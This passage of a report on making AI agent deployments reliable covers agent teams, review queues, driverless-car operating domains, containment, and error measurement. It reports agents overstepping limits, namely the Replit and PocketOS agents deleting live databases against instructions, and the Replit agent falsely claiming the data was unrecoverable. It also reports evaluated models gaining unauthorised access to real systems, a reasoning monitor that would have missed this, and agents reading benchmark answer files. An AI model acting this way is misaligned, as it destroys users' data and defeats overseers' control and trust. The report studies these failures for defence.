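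Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Each agent in a team did its own part, but often no agent looked at the whole system. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system on real data, notice that it missed sick patients, or try to fix it. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference.

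Adding reviewers did not reliably help. The researchers tried separate reviewers, peer review among programmers, and review by the manager. They also tried telling the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with the two strongest models, but not consistently.

In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements, and one programmer, who could change any file, became responsible for the safety of the finished system. This brought teams back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task. On a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, it brought teams within a few points of single agents for every model but one, although diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap on that task.

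The study covered only Claude models, and another Claude model labelled the agents' behaviour. But the result fits the 95 failed runs, in which agents often noticed a problem and didn't fix it. A firm that uses a team of agents should make one checker responsible for the finished work and let it correct the problems it finds.

### When reviewers cannot keep up

Agents work faster than people can read, so human review soon limits how much a firm can produce. Suppose a reviewer can check 10 refunds an hour and the agents complete 12. After an eight-hour day, the reviewer has released 80 refunds and 16 are waiting. Faster agents would lengthen the queue without increasing the number of refunds released. Similarly, a company whose agents write code faster may not ship more software.

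Delays become long well before the reviewer reaches full capacity, because work arrives unevenly. The standard formula for one reviewer, with random arrivals and varying review times, gives these averages:

| Refunds arriving per hour | Average time until released |
|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 30 minutes |
| 9 | 1 hour |
| 9.5 | 2 hours |
| 10 or more | Keeps growing |

A reviewer under this pressure can hurry, which lets more mistakes through, or the firm can choose which refunds to review. Suppose the agents complete 40 refunds an hour and get four wrong. Suppose also that an automatic check and a human reviewer each miss 20% of the wrong refunds, independently of each other, and that the automatic check rejects 5% of the correct ones.

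| Policy | Human reviews per hour | Wrong refunds released per hour |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 4 |
| A person reviews a random quarter | 10 | 3.2 |
| A person reviews only what the automatic check rejects | 5 | 1.4 |
| A person reviews everything | 40 | 0.8 |

Reviewing every refund is the safest of these options but would take more than four people. Using the automatic check first takes half of one person's time and still stops nearly two-thirds of the wrong refunds. It also makes the reviewer's job easier to do well, because about 64% of the refunds that reach the reviewer are wrong, compared with 10% of all refunds. Bainbridge thought people could not watch for rare events, but mistakes are no longer rare in this group.

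The figures depend on the two checkers making independent mistakes, and Anthropic's experiment shows that this can be far from true. Another danger is that nobody ever looks at the 35 refunds an hour that the automatic check passes. The reviewer in this example has time to spare and should use some of it to check a random sample of those refunds, because otherwise the firm cannot know how many wrong ones are getting through.

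## Limiting where an agent operates and what it can damage

Some wrong refunds will get past every check. A firm can still reduce the harm by keeping its agent away from the cases it handles worst, and by limiting what a mistake can damage. Companies that run driverless cars have the most experience keeping a machine within conditions it can handle. Some of the clearest lessons about limiting damage come from two small companies whose coding agents deleted their live databases.

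### How driverless cars stay within their limits

The engineering body SAE International defines the levels of driving automation in its standard J3016. The standard calls the conditions in which a driving system is "specifically designed to function" its "operational design domain". These conditions include location, weather, time of day, and the type of road and traffic. The US Department of Transportation sorts them into six groups: physical infrastructure, operating constraints such as speed limits, objects, connectivity, environmental conditions, and zones such as school areas and construction sites.

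A limit is useful only if the car or its operator can measure it, so "no heavy rain" needs a threshold in millimetres an hour. The operator can enforce some limits before a trip starts, by leaving roads off the car's map or keeping cars in the depot when forecasters expect a storm. The car has to detect other conditions itself, such as fog, a closed lane or mud on a sensor.

What happens at the edge of the domain depends on the level of automation. A Level 3 car prompts a person in the driver's seat to take over. A Level 4 car does all the driving without supervision under certain conditions, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It therefore also has to handle leaving those conditions without a person's help. J3016 requires it to reach a "minimal risk condition", which usually means stopping somewhere it is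 unlikely to cause a crash. A parking space is better than a traffic lane, but a car with a failing sensor may not be able to reach one.

### Waymo's service areas and safety record

Waymo runs Level 4 taxis inside mapped service areas and enlarges those areas in stages. In a new city, the cars first drive with a specialist behind the wheel. They then carry employees with nobody at the wheel, then people from an interest list, and finally the general public. Waymo opened its Dallas service to everyone in August 2026, after nearly 150,000 people from the interest list had used it since February. Freeways are a separate step, and Waymo had not yet begun driverless tests on the city's freeways when the Dallas service opened. A new model of car also starts with a specialist on board, even though Waymo already operates without one elsewhere.

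When a Waymo car's software can't determine what to do, it can request advice from a remote helper. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), helpers in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines give advice but do not steer. Only a US team that handles crashes and other incidents can move a stopped car. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, which gave over 400,000 rides a week. At about 34 rides per helper-hour, helpers can spend an average of no more than about 1.75 minutes on each ride.

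Helpers can also be wrong. Senator Markey's office reports that all seven companies it investigated said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. It adds that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this claim.

Waymo's latest safety study and an independent one both find far fewer crashes than among human drivers.

| | Waymo, September 2026 | IIHS, July 2026 |
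|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | Over 270 million, through June 2026 | About 50 million, through 2024 |
| Cities | Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix, San Francisco | The same, without Atlanta |
| Main result | 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury | 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to police |
| Other result | 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death | 81% fewer crashes that caused an injury |

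Waymo's data through March 2026 imply about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 50. Three is a small number, but chance alone could hardly explain the gap. IIHS found large differences between cities, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. It could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their mileage.

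Waymo's results could partly reflect a choice of easy streets. The company accounts for much of this by comparing its cars with people driving in the same areas, leaving freeways out of the human figures, and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It does not fully adjust for the time of day. The results also can't be used to judge driving in snow, since none of these cities gets much of it. They apply to a car together with its map, weather limits and helpers, so another company could not expect the same results from the car alone.

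### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the cut affected 130,000 customers at one point, and describes videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a day when the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights. The cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. That day they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Waymo does not say how many requests the cars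 sent or how long they waited.

To illustrate how such a backlog can form with invented figures, suppose 1,000 cars each need a one-minute check about once every two hours, and 12 helpers are on duty. The helpers are busy 69% of the time, and the average wait is about three seconds. Then the lights go out, and each car needs a check after every five minutes of driving. The helpers can still clear only 12 requests a minute, which keeps about 60 cars moving. Once the queue has built up, the other 940 are standing still, and each waits more than an hour for an answer. Keeping up would take at least 167 helpers, but only about eight of them would be busy at any moment on an ordinary day.

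A larger fleet makes the demand for help steadier when cars run into trouble independently, but it raises the peak when one event affects them all. Experience with smaller events can therefore be misleading. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was small, and that they worked well in earlier, smaller outages.

The safe stop can fail in the same way. One car stopped at a junction does little harm, but dozens can block a fire engine. Crash statistics will mostly omit these blockages because they don't involve a crash.

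To address this, Waymo is giving its cars information about regional outages so that they cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This reduces the helpers' work but also removes some of their checks on the cars. Waymo does not report how often the helpers' answers had prevented a mistake, so outsiders cannot tell how much the change reduces safety. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. That would be a harder test, since an earthquake could also block roads and cut communications.

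### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio (Transport Topics, *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident*). The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and kept going, according to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

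Waymo's recall covered 3,791 vehicles. The company listed the defect as present in all of them because they used the same driving system, which also let it apply a temporary fix to the whole fleet that day. The fix used weather controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the recall in May.

The temporary fix lowers f, the number of flooded roads the cars meet, but the cars still respond wrongly to the ones they do meet, and the fix leaves some people without a ride in bad weather. This tradeoff is sensible when a company can redraw a map in hours but needs weeks or months to correct a car's behaviour.

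In both San Francisco and San Antonio, the cars recognised the unusual condition but responded badly to it. An operator therefore has to test how the cars respond at the edge of their operating domain, as well as whether their sensors detect that edge.

### An operating domain for a software agent

Most parts of a driving domain have a counterpart in software.

| Driverless taxi | Refund agent |
|---|---|
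| Mapped service area | The tools it may call, and the records it may read or change |
| Permitted roads, speeds and weather | Permitted cases, such as card payments under $500 for orders less than 60 days old |
| Sensors that detect the edge of the domain | A test that flags unfamiliar cases |
| Safe stop | Pay nothing more, finish or reverse the current step, and pass on the case with a record of what the agent did |
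| Remote helpers | Staff who take over the cases the agent cannot handle |
| One new city at a time | One new type of case at a time |

Fixed rules can turn away cases that somebody anticipated, but the firm also needs a test for unfamiliar ones. A program can measure how closely each request resembles past requests that the agent handled correctly. It can also run the agent several times and flag the request if the answers differ, although this, like voting, misses errors that the agent repeats in every run.

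Such a test will also flag many ordinary cases. In the refund example, if a test flags 90 of the 100 unusual requests a month and 5% of the 9,900 ordinary ones, staff will receive 585 requests, 495 of them ordinary. The test is still well worth having, because the unusual requests cause nearly all the losses, but a firm that planned for 100 handovers a month would need almost six times the staff hours it had set aside.

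Agents also need to be designed to stop safely. If a refund agent halts after paying the customer but before updating the order, the order still shows the refund as unpaid, and somebody may pay it again. Databases offer a partial solution called a transaction, a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. But a transaction usually covers only one system, so it cannot include a payment that another company processes.

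Shared events affect software agents too. If a supplier changes its invoice format overnight, every agent that reads those invoices may hand its cases to the same few people the next morning. The firm needs to limit how many cases can wait for a person and set a harmless default for when the queue reaches that limit. For example, the agent might stop accepting new cases and tell customers to expect a delay.

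### When an agent cannot tell where it is

Unlike a self-driving car, an agent can cross its boundary suddenly and without noticing. A car has to drive to the edge of its service area, and its position shows up on a map. An agent that has mistakenly been given the password to a live database can switch to it from a test database in a single command, and the two may look the same to the agent. Its instructions may be its only evidence of which database it is using, and they can be wrong.

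Unlike a self-driving taxi at the edge of its map, agents also look for ways around obstacles, as the one that renamed itself "Alex Turner" did. Limiting an agent's domain only through its instructions therefore gives weak protection. The systems around the agent have to refuse actions outside that domain, regardless of how the agent interprets its environment.

### Ways to contain a mistake

Containment lowers c, the cost of an error that takes effect. The most basic measure is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. An agent that answers questions about orders needs to read them but not change them. The firm can restrict both which records an access key opens and which actions it allows, and the difference is important in the PocketOS case below.

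Keeping test and live systems separate, with different keys, lets an agent experiment without touching customers' data. Delayed deletion, or soft deletion, hides data at once but destroys it only after a set period, so it helps only if somebody notices the mistake within that period. If the chance of noticing a wrong deletion is the same every hour, and noticing takes 12 hours on average, a 48-hour delay will be too short in about 2% of cases. If noticing takes two days on average, the delay will be too short in 37%.

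Independent backups protect against deletions that the other limits fail to prevent. A backup is independent if whatever destroys the original cannot also destroy the copy, so the agent's credentials must not give it access to both.

Retries can also cause damage. Suppose a shop's refund goes through but the confirmation gets lost, so the harness tries again. If this happens with 2% of 10,000 refunds, the shop pays 200 customers twice. The shop can prevent this by making refunds idempotent, meaning that repeating one has no further effect. Each refund gets a unique number, and the payment system ignores any number it has already processed. An agent that loses track of the first attempt could still create a new refund with a new number, so the order system should assign the numbers rather than the agent.

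Some actions can't be undone, but a later step, called a compensating action, can offset their effect. A shop can charge a customer again after a mistaken refund, or cancel a delivery. Compensation is often incomplete, since the customer may have spent the money and a sent email can't be taken back. A workflow should therefore leave the steps that are hardest to reverse until last, after the other steps that might fail have succeeded.

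These safeguards have drawbacks. Delayed deletion takes up storage, customers dislike waiting for refunds, and someone has to maintain two sets of systems and keys. Firms with little at stake may reasonably skip some of these safeguards, but the next two cases show how easily a firm can skip them by accident.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business community SaaStr, was "vibe coding" an app with an agent from the software company Replit, which means he described what the app should do and let the agent write it. After nine days, SaaStr reports, the agent deleted a live database with records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It did this during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change, even though its instructions had included eleven warnings in capital letters.

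The agent then said that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin restored it by hand, according to Fortune (2025). SaaStr calls the agent's statement deception but notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which is a simpler explanation. Either way, a firm should not rely on the agent that caused the damage to say whether the damage is permanent.

The app used a single database for development and real data, which SaaStr had not realised. If the agent had been working on a separate development database, the same command would have destroyed only test data. The freeze did not protect the real data because it was only an instruction, and SaaStr says Replit's product had no way to enforce one.

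Replit soon announced separate databases, better recovery tools and a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and has access only to a read-only copy. Replit keeps a live database for seven days after a user removes it.

Two gaps remain. First, when a user publishes a new version, any changes the agent made to the test database's structure are also applied to the live one. Replit flags changes that could lose data, offers a trial run on a copy, and waits for the user's approval. But if the agent has renamed a column and the user does not confirm that it is a rename, the live data in that column is lost, so a hurried user could cause the kind of loss the separation was meant to prevent. Second, the restriction covers only databases that Replit manages. If a user stores the password to an outside database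 in the project, where the agent can find it, the agent may be able to change that database.

### The PocketOS deletion

An access key left within an agent's reach led to a more serious loss on 24 April 2026, the date given by the AI Incident Database. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, describes how the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when a login failed. The agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a key, found one in an unrelated file, and sent a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, and the backups that PocketOS could see disappeared too.

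The next morning, customers arrived at the rental counters, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway had recovered the data by 27 April.

Afterwards the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Crane treats this statement as a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked to explain itself produces a plausible account whether or not it is accurate. The statement does fit the events, though. The agent's instructions also prohibited destructive actions that no one had requested.

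Railway employee Abdelwahab gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but the programming interface, which the agent used, deleted volumes immediately. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay there would have saved the data. Railway has since extended the delay to the programming interface and to backups.

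Crane had created the key to manage web addresses and says every Railway key carried full powers. Abdelwahab says narrower keys existed, limited to one workspace, project or environment, but accepts that Railway's website did not make the choice clear. A narrower key might not have helped, because apart from a system for connecting outside apps, the options Abdelwahab lists restrict where a key works, not what it can do. A key for managing the live service's web addresses would have had to work in the live environment, where it could perhaps also have deleted the volume. PocketOS needed a key that could only change web addresses.

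Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the backups. According to the Railway documentation that Crane quotes, wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says the backups only appeared to be gone, and that Railway keeps separate disaster copies at another site. The recovery supports his claim that a usable copy existed. But for more than 30 hours Railway could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything, and customers can't easily plan around a backup they don't know about.

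| Limit | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Present, and failed | Present, and failed |
| Separate test and live systems | Missing; would have held | Present, but the key opened both |
| Key restricted to the task | Missing; would have held | Missing; would have held if it restricted actions as well as places |
| Delayed deletion | Not reported | On the website only; would have held on every route |
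| Recoverable copy | Present, although the agent denied it | Present, but took about three days to restore |

Both accounts of the PocketOS case come from people with reputations to protect, and neither company has published a full technical log. But the accounts agree on the central point that the hosting company's system accepted a destructive command because the key was valid. Crane concludes that instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing", and Railway's repairs suggest that it now largely agrees.

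Railway also now steers agents towards a connection with a fixed set of tools and short-lived keys. Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong, because the PocketOS agent did its damage with an old key it found on disk, and a safer connection does not remove old keys. Firms also need to find and cancel those keys.

A firm also should not keep every copy of its data with one provider. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian fund with $124 billion in assets. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) explains that copies in other Google regions did not prevent the loss, and that the fund survived because it had a backup with another company. The newsletter reissued the article after Google blocked Railway's account on 20 May 2026 and took Railway offline, less than a month after the PocketOS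 deletion.

### Boundaries that nobody had tested

In 2026, AI developers found that they too had relied on boundaries that did not exist. Before releasing a model, they test how well it can attack computer systems, in an environment that is supposed to have no connection to the outside world. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that some of these environments had been connected to the internet. The instructions told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but this was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the tests. In six of 141,006 runs, models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

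Anthropic, its partner and the two organisations Anthropic could reach had not noticed. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. A missing boundary had therefore gone undetected for about six months.

Anthropic first described these incidents as mainly operational failures, in which the models had reasonably believed what they were told. In September, it revised that judgment, concluding that the models had seen considerable evidence that their surroundings were real and had tended to explain it away. One model stopped when it recognised a real system, but it usually carried on when researchers reran it from earlier points. In a simulated repeat of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

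Better models reduce the problem, but 30% is far too high for a firm to rely on the agent to recognise the limits of its domain. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It also found that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst case, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

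An agent that is deliberately given a network connection also needs limits on what it may do through it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the Institute had not instructed its models to avoid the internet and was unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

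A firm can easily test whether its limits on an agent work. Before each run, a program with the same access as the agent should try to contact an outside address, read a forbidden record and delete a dummy one. The run should start only if every attempt fails. This test would probably have exposed the open connection in Anthropic's environments. It would have caught the PocketOS problem only if it also searched the agent's files for forgotten keys and tried each one on dummy data. It would not have caught the flaw that let OpenAI's models out of an isolated test environment in July 2026, because nobody knew about the flaw until the models used it.

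## Testing whether the failures were removed, hidden or moved

Testing the limits placed on an agent before a run shows whether they hold, but not whether the whole arrangement makes fewer mistakes than before or whether staff and customers now absorb them. To find that out, a firm has to count every case that comes in, look for failures nobody reported, test the system under abnormal conditions, and work out how rare a failure could be and still show up in its data.

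### Counting every case

Suppose an agent would make 800 errors on 10,000 requests a month. The firm limits it to the easiest 7,000, on which it makes 70 errors. Its error rate drops from 8% to 1%, although it handles no request better than before. Staff now handle the other 3,000 requests, on which the agent would have made the remaining 730 errors, a rate of 24%.

Whether those errors went away depends on the staff. Suppose they get 5% of these requests wrong.

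| Arrangement | Requests | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent handles everything | 10,000 | 800 | 8% |
| Agent handles the easiest requests | 7,000 | 70 | 1% |
| Staff handle the rest | 3,000 | 150 | 5% |
| Agent and staff together | 10,000 | 220 | 2.2% |

The redesign has then removed 580 errors and moved 150 to the staff, who also have 3,000 requests to handle. If the staff got 24% of these requests wrong, as the agent would have, the redesign would have removed no errors. If the firm turned the requests away, its customers would bear the failures.

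The firm has to measure the staff's error rate on these requests. Their usual rate is probably lower, because requests that are hard for an agent are often hard for people too. The firm also has to compare the new arrangement with what it did before it had an agent. If staff used to handle all 10,000 requests with 200 errors, the new arrangement is slightly less accurate, and its benefit is the labour it saves.

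The mix of requests can also change. If 4,000 of next month's requests are hard and the filter still catches them all, the agent's error rate stays at 1%, so a firm that watches only that rate would not notice that staff receive a third more work and total errors rise to 260. If instead 500 hard requests get past the filter and end up among the agent's 7,000, its errors rise from 70 to about 187, and the firm would notice.

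### Error against coverage

The firm could have given the agent 5,000 requests or 9,000 instead of 7,000. To compare these options, it can rank past requests by how confident the agent was in each answer. It then plots the error rate among the requests it would leave to the agent against coverage, the share of all requests that they make up. If the ranking is good, the error rate starts near zero and rises as coverage expands to include harder requests.

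*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports real figures close to the invented ones. The model got 7.3% of 1,218 test prompts wrong. The error rate was 2.6% among the 80% of answers it was most confident in, and the most confident 35% contained no errors. The remaining 20% therefore had an error rate of about 26%.

The average over accepted cases is a poor guide to where to stop accepting them, because the last few are worse than average. Comparing costs on the next case works better. If a request takes $5 of staff time and an error costs $40, handing it to staff saves money when the agent's chance of error exceeds theirs by more than 5/40, or 12.5 percentage points.

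Two almost equally accurate agents can have very different curves. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agents on 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether a patient's kidneys were injured soon after a scan. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. But Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones, so people had to review only 29.6% of its cases to meet the same overall target, compared with 39.2% for GPT-5.4.

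The target was only 76% correct. The researchers, most of whom work at the data company Scale AI, assumed that reviewers would get 90% of their cases right. The study is better evidence for the method than for any of the agents.

A cut-off that looks best on past cases may do worse on new ones, so Chatrath and colleagues chose each cut-off on half the cases, froze it, and tested it on the other half. An agent qualified only if the lower end of a confidence range met the target. GLM-5.2's estimate was 76.2%, but it failed because the lower end was 72.5%. Of the cut-offs that only just met the target on the first half, 46% qualified on the second, compared with 95% of those chosen with a margin of five percentage points.

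*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses experts' grades to find the rule that automates the most work while keeping the error rate among released answers below a set limit. The experts have to grade answers that the rule would release, since other answers may be easier or harder.

### Looking for hidden failures

These calculations need a true count of errors, which the firm's ordinary records may not contain. The most direct way to estimate it is to audit a random sample of the work that passed every check. If auditors find three errors in 300 accepted refunds, the estimated error rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence range from 0.2% to 2.9%. For 7,000 refunds, that is between about 14 and 200 errors. Auditors should work out the right answer before they see the agent's, or they may just agree with it. They should also sample the expensive kinds of request more heavily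 and adjust the estimate for this afterwards.

The firm can measure the escape rate by planting errors. It puts 100 refunds it knows are wrong into the queue, blocks the final payment, and counts how many pass the checks. If 20 pass, the escape rate is about 20%, and plausibly anywhere from 13% to 29%. The firm can then estimate how many real errors it missed. If the checks caught 40 real errors that month, and they catch about 80% of errors, there were about 50 in total and about ten took effect.

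Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands worked in much the same way. Its weakness is that somebody has to invent the planted errors, so they may be easier to spot than an agent's own, and the true escape rate could be higher than the measured one.

Some errors surface late. A customer may notice a missing refund only when the bank statement arrives, and a bug can go unnoticed for months until some input triggers it. If errors surface at a constant rate and take 30 days on average, a firm that follows each case for two weeks will see only 37% of them. Months can be compared only if their cases are followed for the same length of time, because older cases have had longer to attract complaints.

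Staff also repair agents' mistakes without telling anyone. If they correct 5% of 7,000 records a month at six minutes each, they spend 35 hours a month on repairs that don't appear in the agent's error count. The firm should log these repairs, along with near misses, which are errors that only the last check caught. If near misses rise while losses stay flat, the agent or the earlier checks are getting worse, and the firm is relying more on the last check.

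### A customer-service experiment

Few firms publish data that would pass these tests, but one large experiment in customer service comes close. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 680,676 chats from August 2024 at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise an agent that handled standard requests, while another 345 worked without it. Both groups handled all other chats themselves.

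| Kind of chat | Share of chats | Length | Customer returned within seven days | Rating out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable for the agent | 5.8% | 16.8% shorter | No clear change | 0.41 lower |
| Left to people | 94.2% | 1.8% shorter | No clear change | 0.09 higher |
| All chats | 100% | 3.2% shorter | No clear change | No clear change |

Averaged over all chats, the agent saved time and did no visible harm. But ratings clearly dropped in the few chats the agent could take. The chats left to people improved slightly, apparently because workers with an agent switched between conversations less often. Ratings, like losses, therefore have to be calculated separately for each kind of case.

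The agent's own record would also have been misleading, because some of its failures had moved to workers and customers. It finished only 35% of its 11,069 chats alone. Those chats were 65% shorter than similar ones that people handled, and customers were no more likely to return, but they rated the chats 0.86 points lower. Workers took over the other chats. When the monitoring software called in a worker because a customer was frustrated, the chat took 41% longer than a comparable one without the agent, the customer was six percentage points more likely to return, and the rating was 0.93 points lower.

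The comparisons by type of handover are weaker than the randomised ones, because a customer who became frustrated with the agent may have been harder to please anyway. The outcome measures are also rough. Customers rated only 17% of chats, and 43% of all chats led to a repeat contact. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so the experiment is now more useful as a design to copy than as a measure of what agents can do.

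### Testing beyond normal conditions

Outcome data mostly describe normal conditions. To learn what happens under unusual conditions, a firm has to create some deliberately. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines twelve measures based on four dimensions of reliability drawn from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields.

| Dimension | Question | Test |
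|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing each time? | Run each task five times and compare the results, actions and costs |
| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Reword each request five ways, make tools fail with 20% probability, rename fields and change data formats |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | Ask it to rate its confidence after each task |
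| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Have a language model judge each run |

The researchers ran 15 models on 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from another benchmark, τ-bench. They left out 24 other τ-bench tasks because of faults such as wrong answer keys.

The consistency score can help a firm choose a redesign. For a task with success rate p, the score is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two agents can both succeed in 80% of runs but have different scores. If one always succeeds on four-fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest, it scores 1, and the firm can stop giving it the tasks it fails. If the other succeeds 80% of the time on every task, it scores 0.36. Filtering out tasks wouldn't make it more reliable, but voting or retrying after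 a check could.

Most models handled failing tools and renamed fields well, but many did noticeably worse on reworded requests. Recent models broke fewer rules. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The models' confidence also came closer to their real success rates, but on GAIA it became no better at separating their successes from their failures.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the most accurate agent, at 80%, a score of 0.54 for telling its right answers from its wrong ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Sending that agent's least confident answers to staff would reduce its coverage but barely lower the error rate on the answers that remain.

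Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapidly rising accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. This is partly because of how they define reliability. They wanted scores that don't depend on accuracy, so an agent that always fails counts as perfectly consistent, and one that does equally badly on reworded requests counts as robust. The least accurate agent on the tracker, at 17%, scores 0.92 for robustness, close to the 0.97 of the most accurate, so the scores are useful only alongside accuracy. The overall score also leaves out safety, because an average could hide a rare but severe violation.

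The newest models in the study include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The study does not cover Claude Opus 4.8 or later models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which may behave differently. The researchers also used only one harness for each benchmark.

In an early version of the tests, some agents could open a file that contained the GAIA answers, and others found copies of the answers online. The researchers have since blocked these routes, but firms could easily make the same mistake.

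### Failures with a shared cause

The faults in these tests occurred at random, but real faults often affect every case at once, as the San Francisco power cut did with Waymo's cars. An average error rate doesn't show this risk.

Suppose two agents each handle 500 refunds a day and get 1% wrong on average. The first makes about five scattered errors a day. The second makes none on 99 days out of 100, but on the remaining day a change in data format causes it to get all 500 wrong. Staff who can correct 20 errors a day will keep up with the first agent but need 25 days to clean up after the second agent's bad day. A 30-day trial of the second agent has a 74% chance of containing no bad day, in which case all 15,000 refunds would be correct.

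A trial should therefore cover many days, suppliers and software versions as well as many cases. The firm can also cause shared failures on purpose. It might change a data format for every test request at once, or cut off access to the model provider for an hour, and measure how long staff take to clear the resulting queue.

### What a clean record can show

Even when failures are independent, a clean record only puts a likely upper limit on the failure rate. If an agent fails with probability p on each run, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A firm that sees no failures in n runs can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

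| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time at 10,000 cases a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 9 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2½ years |

A single failure raises the last requirement to about 474,000 runs. In two and a half years, the firm will probably have changed its model several times, and runs on the earlier models are weaker evidence about the new one.

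Small tests usually miss rare faults. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes trials in which a tool failed at random at a set rate. At rates of 1 in 1,000 or lower, each group of 50 trials had at most a 5% chance of including a failure, and none of the 90 groups had one. All the groups at a given rate used the same random seed, so the 90 groups may have been little more likely to include a failure than three groups would have been.

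Firms that repeat their tests have the same problem. A firm that runs 100 test cases 3,000 times each has 300,000 runs but learns little about any other case. Chatrath and colleagues treat all runs of one case as a single observation. They also recommend grouping related cases, such as those from the same customer.

The 3/n bound covers kinds of failure that nobody has thought of, as long as future cases resemble the tested ones. A firm that has already found some failures can also make a rough estimate of the chance that the next run will reveal a new kind, by dividing the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of runs. The method goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. If 12 types each appeared once in 2,000 runs, the chance is about 0.6%.

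*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a stopping rule for the same problem. Testers update an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure as results come in, and stop once the limit falls below a level they have chosen. Before any testing, the only valid limit is 100%, because there could be an enormous number of failure types, each very rare.

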